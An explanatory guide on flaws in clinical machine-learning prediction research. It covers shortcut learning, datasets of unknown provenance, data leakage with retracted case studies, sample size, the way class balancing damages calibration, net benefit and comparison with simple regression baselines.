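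Most papers that failed the earlier quality check failed because they left out basic details. Of 215 rejected papers on deep learning, 132 did not adequately explain how the researchers had chosen their final model. Rejection did not prove that a model was bad, and some rejected papers had appeared in prominent journals.

The preprint of the review covered 61 of the papers that passed and rated 54 of them at high risk of bias in at least one respect. The most common reason was the choice of patients, which put 45 papers at high risk. Sixteen papers took their pneumonia patients from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, often without mentioning the children's ages. A model that compares these children with adults who have COVID-19 can do well just by distinguishing children from adults.

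This is a shortcut, a feature that goes with the diagnosis in the dataset but has nothing to do with the disease. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the X-rays. They could still identify which public collection an image came from, with an AUROC between 0.92 and almost 1, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68. The direction of the X-ray beam can also be a shortcut, because staff often take the X-ray from a different direction when patients are too ill to stand.

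People combined public datasets and released them under new names, which introduced hidden duplicates. Roberts and colleagues call these merged collections "Frankenstein datasets". One of them combined several collections, and its creators did not realise that one collection already contained another. Copies of an image could therefore end up in both the training and the test data. One team reported an external validation on a collection that included both of the datasets they had used for training.

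Many researchers also compared their model with the laboratory swab test for COVID-19, although they had used the swab results as the correct diagnoses when training and evaluating the model. Such a study can't show that the model is better than the swab, because whenever the model is right and the swab is wrong, the researchers count an error against the model.

### Stroke and diabetes data of unknown origin

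Several journals have recently retracted papers on clinical models because nobody could say where the data came from. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model research* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) investigated two datasets, on stroke and diabetes, from Kaggle, a Google-owned website where anyone can upload data. Neither dataset came with information on when, where, why or how it was collected. Both scored 0 out of 9 on provenance items from a standard reporting checklist, according to QUT (2026), the university where Gibson works.

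Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies with prediction models built on these two datasets, and 86 review articles that cited the models. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited another. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026), one team wrote that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, and another wrote that it was deploying its model in a local heart clinic. These are the teams' own statements, so it is unclear how many patients the models affected. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* (2026) reports that none of the studies appeared in policy documents.

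A basic inspection would have raised doubts about the datasets, which contained thousands of duplicate patients and very few missing values. Real hospital data nearly always have gaps. Papers that used the same stroke data also gave different origins for it, including clinics in Bangladesh, the World Health Organization and the consulting firm McKinsey. In *Unlocking stroke prediction*, Sahriar, Mauya and colleagues relied on the stroke data's popularity, calling the data "well-known" and concluding that no ethical approval was needed. In their data statement, they labelled the link as a diabetes dataset.

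While following up this work, Gibson and his supervisor Adrian Barnett found a paper in Scientific Reports that described a model for detecting strokes from photographs of faces. The model's training images included Sylvester Stallone as Rambo and many people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial drooping. The journal retracted the paper on 29 June 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026). Barnett had told Kaggle that the images were scientifically worthless, but Kaggle removed them only after a Canadian dental journal complained that it owned the copyright to some of them.

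By 10 July, journals had retracted seven articles that used the stroke and diabetes datasets. The stroke dataset was still online later that month. Kaggle says such data are for benchmarking and development and are not evidence for medical decisions. Researchers continue to use them. A July preprint called the stroke data "widely adopted" and cited a count of over 100 articles, taken from Barnett's criticism of the dataset.

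A public dataset whose provenance is known may still be unsuitable for some purposes. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports that 71% of diabetes prediction studies from 2018 to 2023 used one set of 768 records, all from Pima women in Arizona in the 1980s. Studies that share a dataset can be mistaken for independent replications, so *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026), a systematic review, records which studies reused the same data.

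### Signs for reviewers

Roberts and colleagues recommend that journals use reviewers from both medicine and machine learning, because each group notices different faults. Recognizing most of the signs below takes no programming skill, and a clinician may be better able than a statistician to see that an input arrives too late or that an outcome is a poor stand-in for health.

| Fault | Sign in the paper | What to ask the authors for |
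|---|---|---|
| No decision depends on the prediction | The authors compare their model with other algorithms but never with the test or score that staff already use | The action a high score would trigger, and a comparison with current practice |
| Detection presented as prediction | Inputs and outcome come from the same visit or survey, with no follow-up period | The dates of both |
| Inputs from after time zero | The authors state no moment of prediction, or the inputs include totals for a whole stay or lifetime | The time at which staff would have recorded each input, and results without the doubtful ones |
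| Poor proxy outcome | The outcome is a cost, a billing code or a self-report | Results against a direct measure of health, separately for different groups of patients |
| Shortcuts | Patients with and without the disease come from different sources, or the authors don't report age and sex for each group | The source, age and sex of each group and, for scans, a test with the relevant organ blanked out |
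| Hidden duplicates | The authors merged public collections, or their external test set is itself a compilation | The original source of every part, and a count of duplicate records |
| Unknown origin | The reference for the data leads only to a download page or to other papers that used them | The hospital, the dates, the method of collection and the ethics approval |

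## Keeping test data separate from training data

A team has to make sure that the patients in its test data don't influence the model. If they do, the model will do better in its test than it will on a ward, and often the only visible sign of this data leakage is a very good test result.

Inputs recorded after time zero are one cause of leakage. But leakage can also happen when every input is legitimate, for example if the developers use the test patients' records to decide which variables to include.

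### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight types of leakage in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. Four come from failing to separate the training and test data, one from an input the model should not have, and three from test data that don't represent the patients the researchers make claims about. They also keep an online list of affected research, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. The two examples with numbers below come from this list. The examples for processing and time order are hypothetical. The list contains no medical paper with the time-order problem.

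| Type | What happens | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| No test data | The developers judge the model on the patients they trained it on | A review of 71 medical papers found this in 27 |
| Processing before the split | A step such as filling in missing values uses all the records | Researchers with few sick patients add copies of their records, and copies of one patient end up in both the training and the test data |
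| Variable selection before the split | The developers choose the inputs that best predict the outcome in all patients, including the test patients | A review of 71 papers in clinical epidemiology found this in 48 |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both sets | Merged collections of COVID-19 X-rays contained some images twice |
| Illegitimate input | An input gives away the outcome | A model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it |
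| Wrong time order | Some test records are older than the training records | A hospital trains a sepsis model on patients from 2024 and tests it on patients from 2022, so the model has learned from treatments and coding habits that came later |
| Related records | Records in the two sets come from the same people | A model meant to predict gene mutations in new patients had the same patients' tissue in both sets |
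| Sampling bias | The test data leave out some kinds of patient | An autism study excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

Unlike earlier writers, Kapoor and Narayanan count sampling bias as leakage, because like other kinds of leakage it inflates the results and creates a link between inputs and outcome that won't hold for the patients of interest.

Kapoor and Narayanan's article drew on 22 papers that had reported leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. By May 2024 the online list covered 30 fields and 648 studies. Neither total shows how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan collected reports of errors, and fields that nobody has checked are missing. They couldn't search systematically because different fields use different words for the same mistake. They call their total a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers and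 did not check the code. Some entries also omit how many papers the reviewers examined. In the four "medicine" entries that give this number, the affected share ranges from 3 of 15 papers to 21 of 24.

Experts make these mistakes too. Narayanan admits to several such failures in his own work and expects more. He and Kapoor also checked 12 political science papers on predicting civil wars, using the code and data the researchers had shared. Four of the papers claimed that complex machine learning did better than older statistical models, and all four had leakage that nobody could have caught by reading the papers. After correction, the complex models were no better in three cases and only slightly better in the fourth.

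### Why variable selection belongs inside the test

*The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, gives an example with 50 patients, half of whom have a disease, and 5,000 random numbers as measurements for each patient. No model can do better than tossing a coin, so the true error rate is 50%. A researcher first picks the 100 measurements that correlate most strongly with the disease, then builds a model from them and tests it by cross-validation. The apparent error rate is about 3%.

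With only 50 patients, a random measurement has about a 2% chance of having a correlation with the disease of 0.33 or more in either direction, so the researcher can expect to find about 100 such measurements among the 5,000. On each of them, the averages for sick and healthy patients differ by about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Together, these 100 measurements separate the two groups almost perfectly.

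Cross-validation is supposed to expose this kind of coincidence, because the model never trains on the patient it is predicting. But the 100 measurements had already been chosen because they happened to separate these 50 patients, including the one being predicted.

The correct order is:

1. Divide the patients into groups, for example five groups of ten.
2. Set one group aside.
3. Choose the 100 best measurements using only the other 40 patients, and train the model on those patients.
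4. Predict the disease in the ten patients set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other groups, choosing the measurements again every time, and average the errors.

The error rate is then about 50%, as it should be. The chosen measurements also change considerably from one round to the next, which should itself make the researcher suspicious.

### The brain-scan test for suicidal thoughts

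In 2017, Marcel Just of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues reported in Nature Human Behaviour that machine learning could identify young people with suicidal thoughts from brain scans with 91% accuracy. According to Retraction Watch's *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place* (2023), the team scanned 79 young adults who were thinking about words such as "death", "trouble" and "carefree". They excluded participants whose scans they considered too noisy and based the main analysis on 34 people, 17 with suicidal thoughts and 17 without. They trained the program on 33 of these people, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each person. It correctly classified 15 of the 17 with suicidal thoughts and 16 of the 17 without. The team also reported 87% accuracy for 21 of the excluded participants. The journal published the paper even though its reviewers had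 recommended rejection.

Other researchers immediately objected to the small sample. Dukart et al. (2021) called for stricter cross-validation with fewer subjective choices and, ideally, a test on separate data. Just's team acknowledged that the sample was limited but defended the work and said a larger study was under way.

Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023) explains how two other critics found the specific fault. In 2020 Timothy Verstynen, a psychologist at the same university, reread the paper while looking for an example to use in his data science course. He noticed an inconsistency in how the team had chosen the model's inputs, which suggested that information about the left-out participants had reached the model. Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania tried to reproduce the result and couldn't, and at first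 he assumed the mistake was his own. They could investigate only because Just's team had shared its code and some of its data after earlier criticism.

The team thanked the critics for raising the problem but did not follow up, so in summer 2020 the critics submitted a formal comment to the journal. While revising their reply, Just and his co-authors confirmed that the method was flawed, and they retracted the paper in April 2023. According to the retraction notice, the accuracy was inflated because the inputs "were tuned to that particular dataset". This is the same kind of error as in the textbook example, but it doesn't prove that the scans contained no information. Just maintained that the main effect was real and that the error had only exaggerated it. Simon Eickhoff, who had worked on the 2021 critique, would have preferred to keep the paper online alongside the criticisms.

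By then, other papers had cited the study 134 times, and it had helped Just and a co-author win a $3.8 million grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health for the larger study. Just, Mason and colleagues published that study, *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self*, in March 2026. *How “mindreading” AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts* (Dolan, 2026) reports that its accuracy was 57% to 61% in 154 people, after the researchers had excluded another 77 whose minds wandered during the scan. Of the 154, 89 had suicidal thoughts, so a program that labelled everyone as having them would have been right 58% of the time. Unless the researchers adjusted the accuracy for the unequal groups, the scans added almost nothing. Even if they did adjust it, the result supports at most a weak effect, and Just himself says the method is not practical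 for routine screening.

### The cancer test based on microbes

In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) looked for the DNA of bacteria and viruses in 17,625 samples from more than 10,000 people with cancer. They trained models to recognise each of more than 30 types of cancer by its microbes, and most of the models were 95% to 100% accurate. Some used only blood, which raised hopes of a blood test.

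Critics became suspicious because the models relied on some microbes that nobody had ever reported in humans, including species known only from the ocean or from extreme environments. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) therefore reanalysed the data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* and found two separate errors, either of which was enough to invalidate the results.

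One error was that the software counted human DNA fragments as bacteria. Nearly all the DNA in a tumour sample is human, and Poore and colleagues' filter let millions of human fragments through. They compared what remained with a database of microbes, but many of the bacterial genomes in it contained stretches of mislabelled human DNA. Poore and colleagues had reported an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments per bladder sample, but Gihawi and colleagues found 36.

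The other error was leakage. Poore and colleagues adjusted the counts to remove differences between batches of samples, but the adjustment accidentally gave each type of cancer its own distinctive values. For example, none of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, contained DNA from the virus *Hepandensovirus*. After the adjustment, 71 of the 79 had the value 3.078874655 for this virus, and only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low. A model could therefore identify the cancer quite well from this artificial value. Dividing the samples into training and test data afterwards didn't help, because both parts contained the same artificial values.

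Gihawi and colleagues checked how much the models depended on such values by selecting samples and microbes for which every original count was zero. A model can't learn anything from a table of zeros, but when they replaced the zeros with the adjusted values and ran Poore and colleagues' code on 12,803 tumours, the models had a median sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 90%. Of the 32 models, 14 did at least as well as the published versions.

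Gihawi and colleagues could not determine which step had gone wrong, but they suspected the adjustment had used the cancer types. The blogger gtonkinhill points out in *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* that such methods need a careful study design to separate batch effects from the variable of interest, and that microbiome studies rarely have one. For instance, if a single hospital supplied all the samples of one cancer, no calculation could separate the hospital's effect from the cancer's.

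All the authors agreed to retract the paper in June 2024, when it had 610 citations, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024). More than a dozen other studies had already used its data. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of them, on predicting cancer survival and response to drugs, because they couldn't reproduce their results with an updated method. Poore and some colleagues had also founded a company, Micronoma, based on the findings, according to *Cancer microbiome drama* on the personal blog birgitrijvers. A later sequencing study at Johns Hopkins University found far less microbial DNA in tumours, though it did find some microbes that doctors already associate with cancer, such as human papillomavirus, according to ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between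 cancer and microbiome*.

### Which types matter most

Leakage produced most or all of the reported accuracy in both of these cases, but many leaks have almost no effect. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) analysed 2,047 public datasets, running each analysis once correctly and once with a deliberate error. The table shows how much various errors raised the AUROC on average.

| Error | Average rise in AUROC |
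|---|---|
| Rescaling variables or removing outliers using all the data | 0.000 |
| Choosing variables using all the data, with fewer variables than records | 0.001 |
| The same, with more than one variable for every ten records | 0.018 |
| Using the test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Replacing each category with its outcome rate, calculated from all the data | 0.021 |
| Mixing older and newer records at random when patterns change over time | 0.023 |
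| Picking the best of ten models by their test results | 0.040 |
| Running a model from ten random starting points and reporting the best result | 0.016 or 0.045, in different experiments |

Roth concludes that textbooks overemphasise rescaling, and that the bigger danger is using the test results to choose what to report. Copies of test records in the training data also seriously distorted the test results, especially with flexible models that can memorise individual records.

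Part of the 0.040 rise from picking the best of ten models is the real benefit of choosing a better model, because Roth compared the best model with one chosen at random. Roth attributes roughly 90% of the rise to chance in a typical dataset of about 1,900 records, but only about 8% in datasets of 100,000 records.

Most of these effects are much larger in small datasets, which are common in medicine. Picking the best model by its test result raised the AUROC by 0.115 with 50 records, compared with 0.053 with 2,000. Copying the records of the rarer group before splitting the data raised the AUROC by 0.247 with 50 records and by 0.069 with 2,000.

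Choosing variables too early made a useless model look almost perfect in the textbook simulation, but did much less harm in Roth's experiments. This is because the simulation had 100 variables for every patient, while Roth's typical dataset had about 100 records for every variable. Brain scans and genetic data are closer to the simulation. Ordinary rescaling did no harm in Roth's experiments, but the adjustment in the cancer study was disastrous, probably because it used the diagnoses. So the steps to worry about most are those that use the outcome, particularly when there are many variables and few patients.

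The datasets were mostly tidy academic benchmarks. They included no collections of medical records or images, and only one was used to test what happens when related records are in both the training and test sets. Roth expects that error to have a larger effect in data with several records per patient. Roth develops software for preventing leakage, though the experiments did not use it. A small average in this table does not justify a hospital skipping a precaution that has no downside.

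### A procedure for separating the data

The team should first decide which records must stay in the same set. If a patient has three scans, all three must go into either the training set or the test set, and the same applies to repeated admissions and to several samples from one tumour. If the model is meant to work in other hospitals, the team should keep all of each hospital's records in the same set. If it is meant to work next year, the test patients should come from a later period than the training patients.

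The team should set aside a test set before anyone examines how the variables relate to the outcome. Ideally, someone outside the project holds it, as the organisers of machine-learning competitions do. The test set is most useful if it comes from a later period or another hospital. Setting aside a random fifth of a small dataset has the disadvantages that Collins and colleagues describe, so a team with only a few hundred patients may do better to cross-validate on all of them and look for outside data later.

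Within the remaining data, developers have to repeat every step that learns from the records in each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training patients. These steps include filling in missing values, rescaling, copying records from the rarer group and choosing variables. For example, developers can replace a missing blood pressure with the average of the training patients, and they should use that same average for gaps in the test patients' records.

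Choosing between models or settings requires a second loop inside the first, an arrangement called nested cross-validation. The inner loop divides the training patients again to find the best settings, and the outer loop tests the result on patients whose data were not used in that choice. With five outer groups, five inner groups and 20 possible settings, the computer has to fit 500 models in the inner loops alone, but the computing time is manageable for most tables of patient data.

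When the model is final, the team opens the locked test set, tests the model once and reports the result, whatever it is. If they then change the model and test it again, they are using the test data to choose a model.

One way to check for leaks is to shuffle the outcomes at random among the patients and repeat the whole analysis. The model should then do no better than chance, and if it still does well, there is a leak. The shuffling has to come before any processing. In the textbook example, a researcher who shuffled the diagnoses and then chose 100 new measurements would again get an error rate of about 3% and discover the leak. If the researcher shuffled the diagnoses only after choosing the measurements, the error rate would be about 50% and the researcher would miss the leak.

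The team should also search for duplicates and for any single variable that predicts the outcome suspiciously well. A clinician should then look at the variables the model relies on most, since implausible microbes led Gihawi and colleagues to the errors in the cancer study. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a 21-question form on which researchers justify their split, their inputs and their choice of test patients. Using it would have exposed the leakage in all four civil war papers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that filling in the form requires some expertise, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

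### Software that enforces the separation

Some of this procedure is easy to automate. The Pipelines feature in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, learns rescaling and similar steps from the training patients in each round. With most general tools, however, the user must still specify which records belong together and which steps to repeat.

*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) presents a package for the programming language R. The user states whether to divide the data by patient, batch, study or time, and the package keeps the groups apart and processes the data within each round of training and testing. It can then audit the result by shuffling outcomes and by looking for duplicates and for inputs that reveal the outcome. Some of these functions don't yet work for survival analysis, which is common in cancer research.

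Korkmaz's demonstration also shows that splitting the data correctly is not enough. It uses 40 simulated patients with three measurements each and inputs that are mostly noise. With proper precautions, the AUROC was 0.54, close to chance. Korkmaz then added an input calculated from each patient's own outcomes, and the AUROC rose to 0.92, even though the package still kept each patient's records together.

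*RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) describes a Python package that focuses on choosing variables and uses nested cross-validation. In each outer round, the package repeats the selection on many random samples of the training patients and by default keeps only the variables chosen at least 70% of the time. Because the package does the selection inside each round, users can't accidentally choose variables on the full dataset while working within it. However, the resulting model sometimes performs slightly worse than one that uses every variable.

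Other programs look for leakage in existing code. Roth cites one that checks analysis notebooks with 93% precision, meaning that 93% of its warnings are correct. This figure doesn't measure how many leaks the program misses.

Clinicians who analyse their own data would probably benefit from one of these packages, which remove several opportunities for error and have few drawbacks. But Korkmaz and Barnard tested their software on datasets rather than with inexperienced users, so it is unclear how many mistakes it would prevent in practice. Software also can't determine whether a drug on a patient's chart was prescribed before or after the diagnosis, or prevent errors introduced before the user loaded the data. The researchers who downloaded Poore and colleagues' adjusted counts could have split them perfectly and still obtained false results, so anyone who uses processed data should ask for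 the original measurements and the code used to process them.

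## Checking sample size, calibration and clinical usefulness

Keeping the test data separate makes the test fair, but the model can still be bad. Statistical software will fit a model to 80 patients just as it will to 80,000. Most packages also classify a patient as positive at a predicted risk of 50% unless the user chooses another threshold. The program usually runs without an error message even if the model is poor, so the user has to judge whether there are enough patients, whether the predicted risks are accurate, whether acting on them would do more good than harm, and whether a simpler model would work as well.

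### Sample size

For a long time, researchers planned studies by a rule of thumb: at least ten events per predictor, where an event is a patient who has the outcome. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018), in *Sample size formulae for developing a multivariable prediction model*, proposed calculating the number from the amount of overfitting a team is willing to accept. *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression* (2026) gives the formula as:

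n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

- n is the number of patients needed to develop the model.
- p is the number of predictor parameters, meaning the weights the software has to estimate. A blood group with four categories needs three. Every candidate counts, including those the team later drops.
- S is the target shrinkage factor. An overfitted model gives risks that are too extreme, and S is the number by which its weights must be multiplied to correct this. A value of 1 means no overfitting, and researchers usually aim for 0.9.
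- R² is the Cox-Snell R² the team expects, a measure of how much better the model fits the data than one that gives everybody the average risk.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a team has 20 parameters, wants S = 0.9 and expects R² = 0.1. R²/S is then 0.111, and ln(1 − 0.111) is −0.118. Multiplying by S − 1, which is −0.1, gives 0.0118. Dividing 20 by 0.0118 gives the required sample size, about 1,700 patients. With only 500 patients, S would be about 0.73, so the weights would need to shrink by about 27%.

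The weak point is that the team has to guess R² before it has a model. For a yes-or-no outcome, the maximum R² is 0.75 when half the patients have the outcome and 0.33 when 5% do. One option is to assume 15% of the maximum. When 5% of patients have the outcome, that makes R² about 0.05, and the same 20 parameters then require about 3,600 patients. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* tested this assumption in simulations with ten predictors. When all ten were related to the outcome, the models' R² was higher than assumed in all 500 repetitions, so the assumption was cautious.

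Shrinkage is one of three criteria for sample size. According to *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, the free program pmsampsize also calculates how many patients the team needs to keep the model's apparent fit close to its true fit, and to estimate the average risk precisely. The team should use the largest of the three numbers. In an example from *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a model with 19 parameters needs 378 patients for shrinkage but 488 to keep apparent fit close to true fit. The paper, a systematic review, concludes that studies developing prediction models are not considering these requirements.

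Some teams calculate the required sample size properly. *Development and internal–external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026), a study of coronary artery disease, counted all 32 candidate parameters before selecting any, assumed an R² of 0.15 and calculated that it needed 1,756 patients. It had 2,067. The lung-tumour study that Gensheimer picked at random had 80 tumours and at least 112 candidate predictors. Even with a generous R² of 0.3, the formula would have required about 2,800 tumours. The formula is for ordinary regression, and methods that shrink the weights automatically may need fewer patients, but 80 would hardly be enough.

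A team whose sample is too small can use clinical knowledge to choose fewer predictors before looking at the outcomes, or it can test and adjust an existing model.

### Calibration and artificial balancing

If a well-calibrated model gives 200 patients a risk of 10%, about 20 of them will have the condition. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) describes two standard measures of calibration. The calibration intercept is 0 when the predicted risks are right on average and negative when they are too high. The calibration slope is 1 when the spread of the predicted risks is right and below 1 when they are too extreme. Researchers also use the Brier score, which is lower for better predictions. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if the patient had the condition,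 0 if not).

Many developers unintentionally damage a model's calibration by balancing its training data. When only 5% of patients have a condition, a model with the default 50% threshold flags almost nobody, so developers often adjust the training data until half the patients in it have the condition. They can remove records of patients without the condition (undersampling), duplicate records of patients with it (oversampling), or use SMOTE, which creates artificial patients partway between real ones.

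To raise the share of patients with a condition from 5% to 50% of the training data by undersampling, developers keep every patient who has it and only one in 19 of the others. Among 100 similar patients with a true risk of 10%, all 10 with the condition remain, but on average only about 4.7 of the other 90 do. The model learns from a group in which 10 out of 14.7 patients have the condition, so it gives patients like these a risk of 68%. Including each patient with the condition 19 times has the same effect.

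| True risk | Risk after balancing from 5% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.6% | 10% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 83% |

The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not reveal the problem. But a doctor who uses this model to treat everyone with a predicted risk above 10% will treat everyone whose actual risk is above 0.6%.

Balancing is very common. Yang (2022) reports that its use in developing models based on health records grew between 2009 and 2019. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) counted 34,416 works that cite the original SMOTE paper, half of them from outside computer science. From a random sample of 300 applications, it estimates that 37% balanced the whole dataset before splitting it, which also causes leakage.

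Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested balancing on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. Without balancing, the calibration intercept was close to 0. With balancing, it fell to between −1.3 and −1.5, so the predicted odds of cancer were roughly four times too high, which is about what one would expect from the arithmetic above. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. Balancing raised the sensitivity from about 30% to around 70%, but so did lowering the unbalanced model's threshold from 50% to 19%, which kept the predicted risks accurate.

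That study used only logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, which adds up weighted predictors and converts the total into a probability. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to six algorithms and 18 simulated situations, with 2,000 datasets for each. In every situation, the models without balancing were calibrated at least as well as the balanced ones.

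Real patient data give much the same result. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total. Balancing lowered the AUROC by a median of 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, and worsened the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. In a model for detecting undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people had, undersampling left the AUROC at 0.83 but raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184, worse than the 0.038 from assigning everyone a 4% risk. In the one case where balancing clearly improved the AUROC, for low blood sugar in intensive care (0.88 to 0.91), the Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118.

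Training on the original data does not guarantee good calibration either. Andersen and colleagues' model of cardiovascular death had a calibration intercept of −3.3 before balancing, perhaps because the software was already giving the two groups equal weight. Many packages offer this weighting as a setting, and in logistic regression it distorts the risks just as copying patients does.

### Recalibration as a repair

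Defenders of balancing reply that a developer can correct the predicted risks afterwards. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, by Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, derives a simple correction for undersampling and copying. In the example above, dividing the predicted odds by 19 would turn the 68% back into 10%.

Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested EchoNext-Mini, a publicly released model for detecting heart disease from electrocardiograms, on 45,878 patients. About 5% had aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, but the model's average predicted risk of it was 40%. The model also overestimated the risk on its developers' test data, so the move to a new hospital did not cause the problem. Adjusting the odds using the published frequency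 of the disease in the training data brought the average to within one percentage point of the actual rate, without using any local outcomes. For pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart), which 0.6% of the patients had, the adjusted risks were still slightly less accurate than giving every patient the average risk.

SMOTE is harder to undo because it changes the characteristics of the patients with the condition as well as their number. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the simple correction fails for SMOTE but that recalibration on held-out data works. Across five public datasets, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.052 without balancing, 0.186 with undersampling, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.021 with SMOTE followed by recalibration.

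Liu's main comparison has no model that was recalibrated without SMOTE, so the improvement from SMOTE plus recalibration may be due to recalibration alone. SMOTE raised the AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867, but after recalibration it fell to 0.848, partly because recalibration used up some of the training data. In four of the five datasets, at least 23% of the records had the outcome, so there was little imbalance to correct.

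Carriero and colleagues had less success with recalibration, which did not always repair their balanced models. This is compatible with Liu's result because Carriero and colleagues only shifted all the risks up or down together, while Liu's methods could also change how spread out the risks were.

*External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* (2026) includes the comparison that Liu's lacks. Its logistic regression model predicted which stroke patients would reach hospital late. The Brier score was 0.122 without SMOTE or recalibration, and SMOTE worsened it to 0.180. Recalibration, which required outcomes from the second hospital, brought it back to 0.123, no better than leaving SMOTE out.

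Balancing may help some weak algorithms, and some developers need only a ranking of patients. For two strong algorithms in Intharah and colleagues' own tests, however, moving the threshold gave a better combination of sensitivity and specificity than SMOTE did. For a model that gives doctors risk estimates, the sensible default is to leave the data unbalanced and choose the threshold on clinical grounds.

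### Net benefit

A threshold of 10%, as in the ADNEX example, means accepting up to nine false alerts for each true one. Net benefit uses this exchange rate to put true and false alerts on the same scale:

Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

Here TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, n the number of patients and t the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. The tool in the 1,000-patient table correctly flagged 40 patients and wrongly flagged 95. At t = 10%, a false alert does a ninth as much harm as a true alert does good, so the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.095/9, or about 0.029. This is equivalent to finding 29 sick patients per 1,000 with no false alerts. At t = 40%, the harm rises to two-thirds and the net benefit falls to about −0.023, so the hospital would be better off without the tool.

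| t | False alerts acceptable per true one | Net benefit of the tool | Net benefit of treating everyone | Net benefit of treating no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.029 | −0.056 | 0 |
| 40% | 1.5 | −0.023 | −0.583 | 0 |

The tool is better than no alerts if t is below its PPV of about 30%, and better than treating everyone if t is above about 1.2%. A harmless response that needs few resources, such as an extra set of observations, might justify a t near the bottom of this range. A risky drug might need a t above it.

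The table flags the same patients at every value of t. Normally the hospital would raise the alert threshold along with t, and the tool would flag fewer people. If the model is well calibrated, the patients it flags at 40% or above have an average risk of at least 40%, so the net benefit can't fall below zero except by chance. A clearly negative net benefit is therefore a sign of miscalibration. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' study, the balanced models were miscalibrated and did more harm than good at thresholds of 30% or higher.

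When a disease is common, it can be hard for a model to do better than treating everyone. In Otabor and colleagues' study, 47% of patients had some form of structural heart disease, and using the model to choose whom to scan was better than scanning everyone only at thresholds of about 10% or higher.

A model can also have a high AUROC and no clinical value. *Stronger Baseline Models* (Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 competition to predict sepsis in which teams trained their models on 40,336 patients from two hospitals. The winning team reported an AUROC of 0.868 in cross-validation. The top five teams all scored below zero at a third hospital on the organisers' measure of clinical usefulness.

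### Comparison with a simple model

A complex model takes more work to build and check than a simple one, so its developers should show that it performs better. The usual comparison is logistic regression, and developers should seriously try to make the regression perform well. Wolfrath and colleagues complain that many papers omit the comparison or use a regression that nobody has tried to improve, for example by letting the effect of age follow a curve.

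Wolfrath and colleagues compared four published models with carefully made regressions. They rebuilt two of the models and used the published results for the other two. One of the rebuilt models was a transformer, a type of neural network, for diagnosing heart disease, with a published accuracy of 96%. Their reconstruction was 90% accurate and logistic regression was 87% accurate, a difference of one patient in a test set of about 30. On data from other hospitals, the regression was more accurate (74% against 70%). The table adds results from two of the studies described above.

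| Prediction | Complex model | AUROC of complex model | AUROC of logistic regression | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, at other hospitals | Neural network | 0.77 | 0.80 | Wolfrath and colleagues |
| Death within 90 days of stomach cancer surgery | Combination of models chosen by AutoML | 0.77 | 0.75 | Wolfrath and colleagues |
| Death from COVID-19 | Neural network | about 0.70 | about 0.83 | Wolfrath and colleagues |
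| Raised ketones in type 1 diabetes | Tabular foundation model | 0.78 | 0.76 | Andersen and colleagues |
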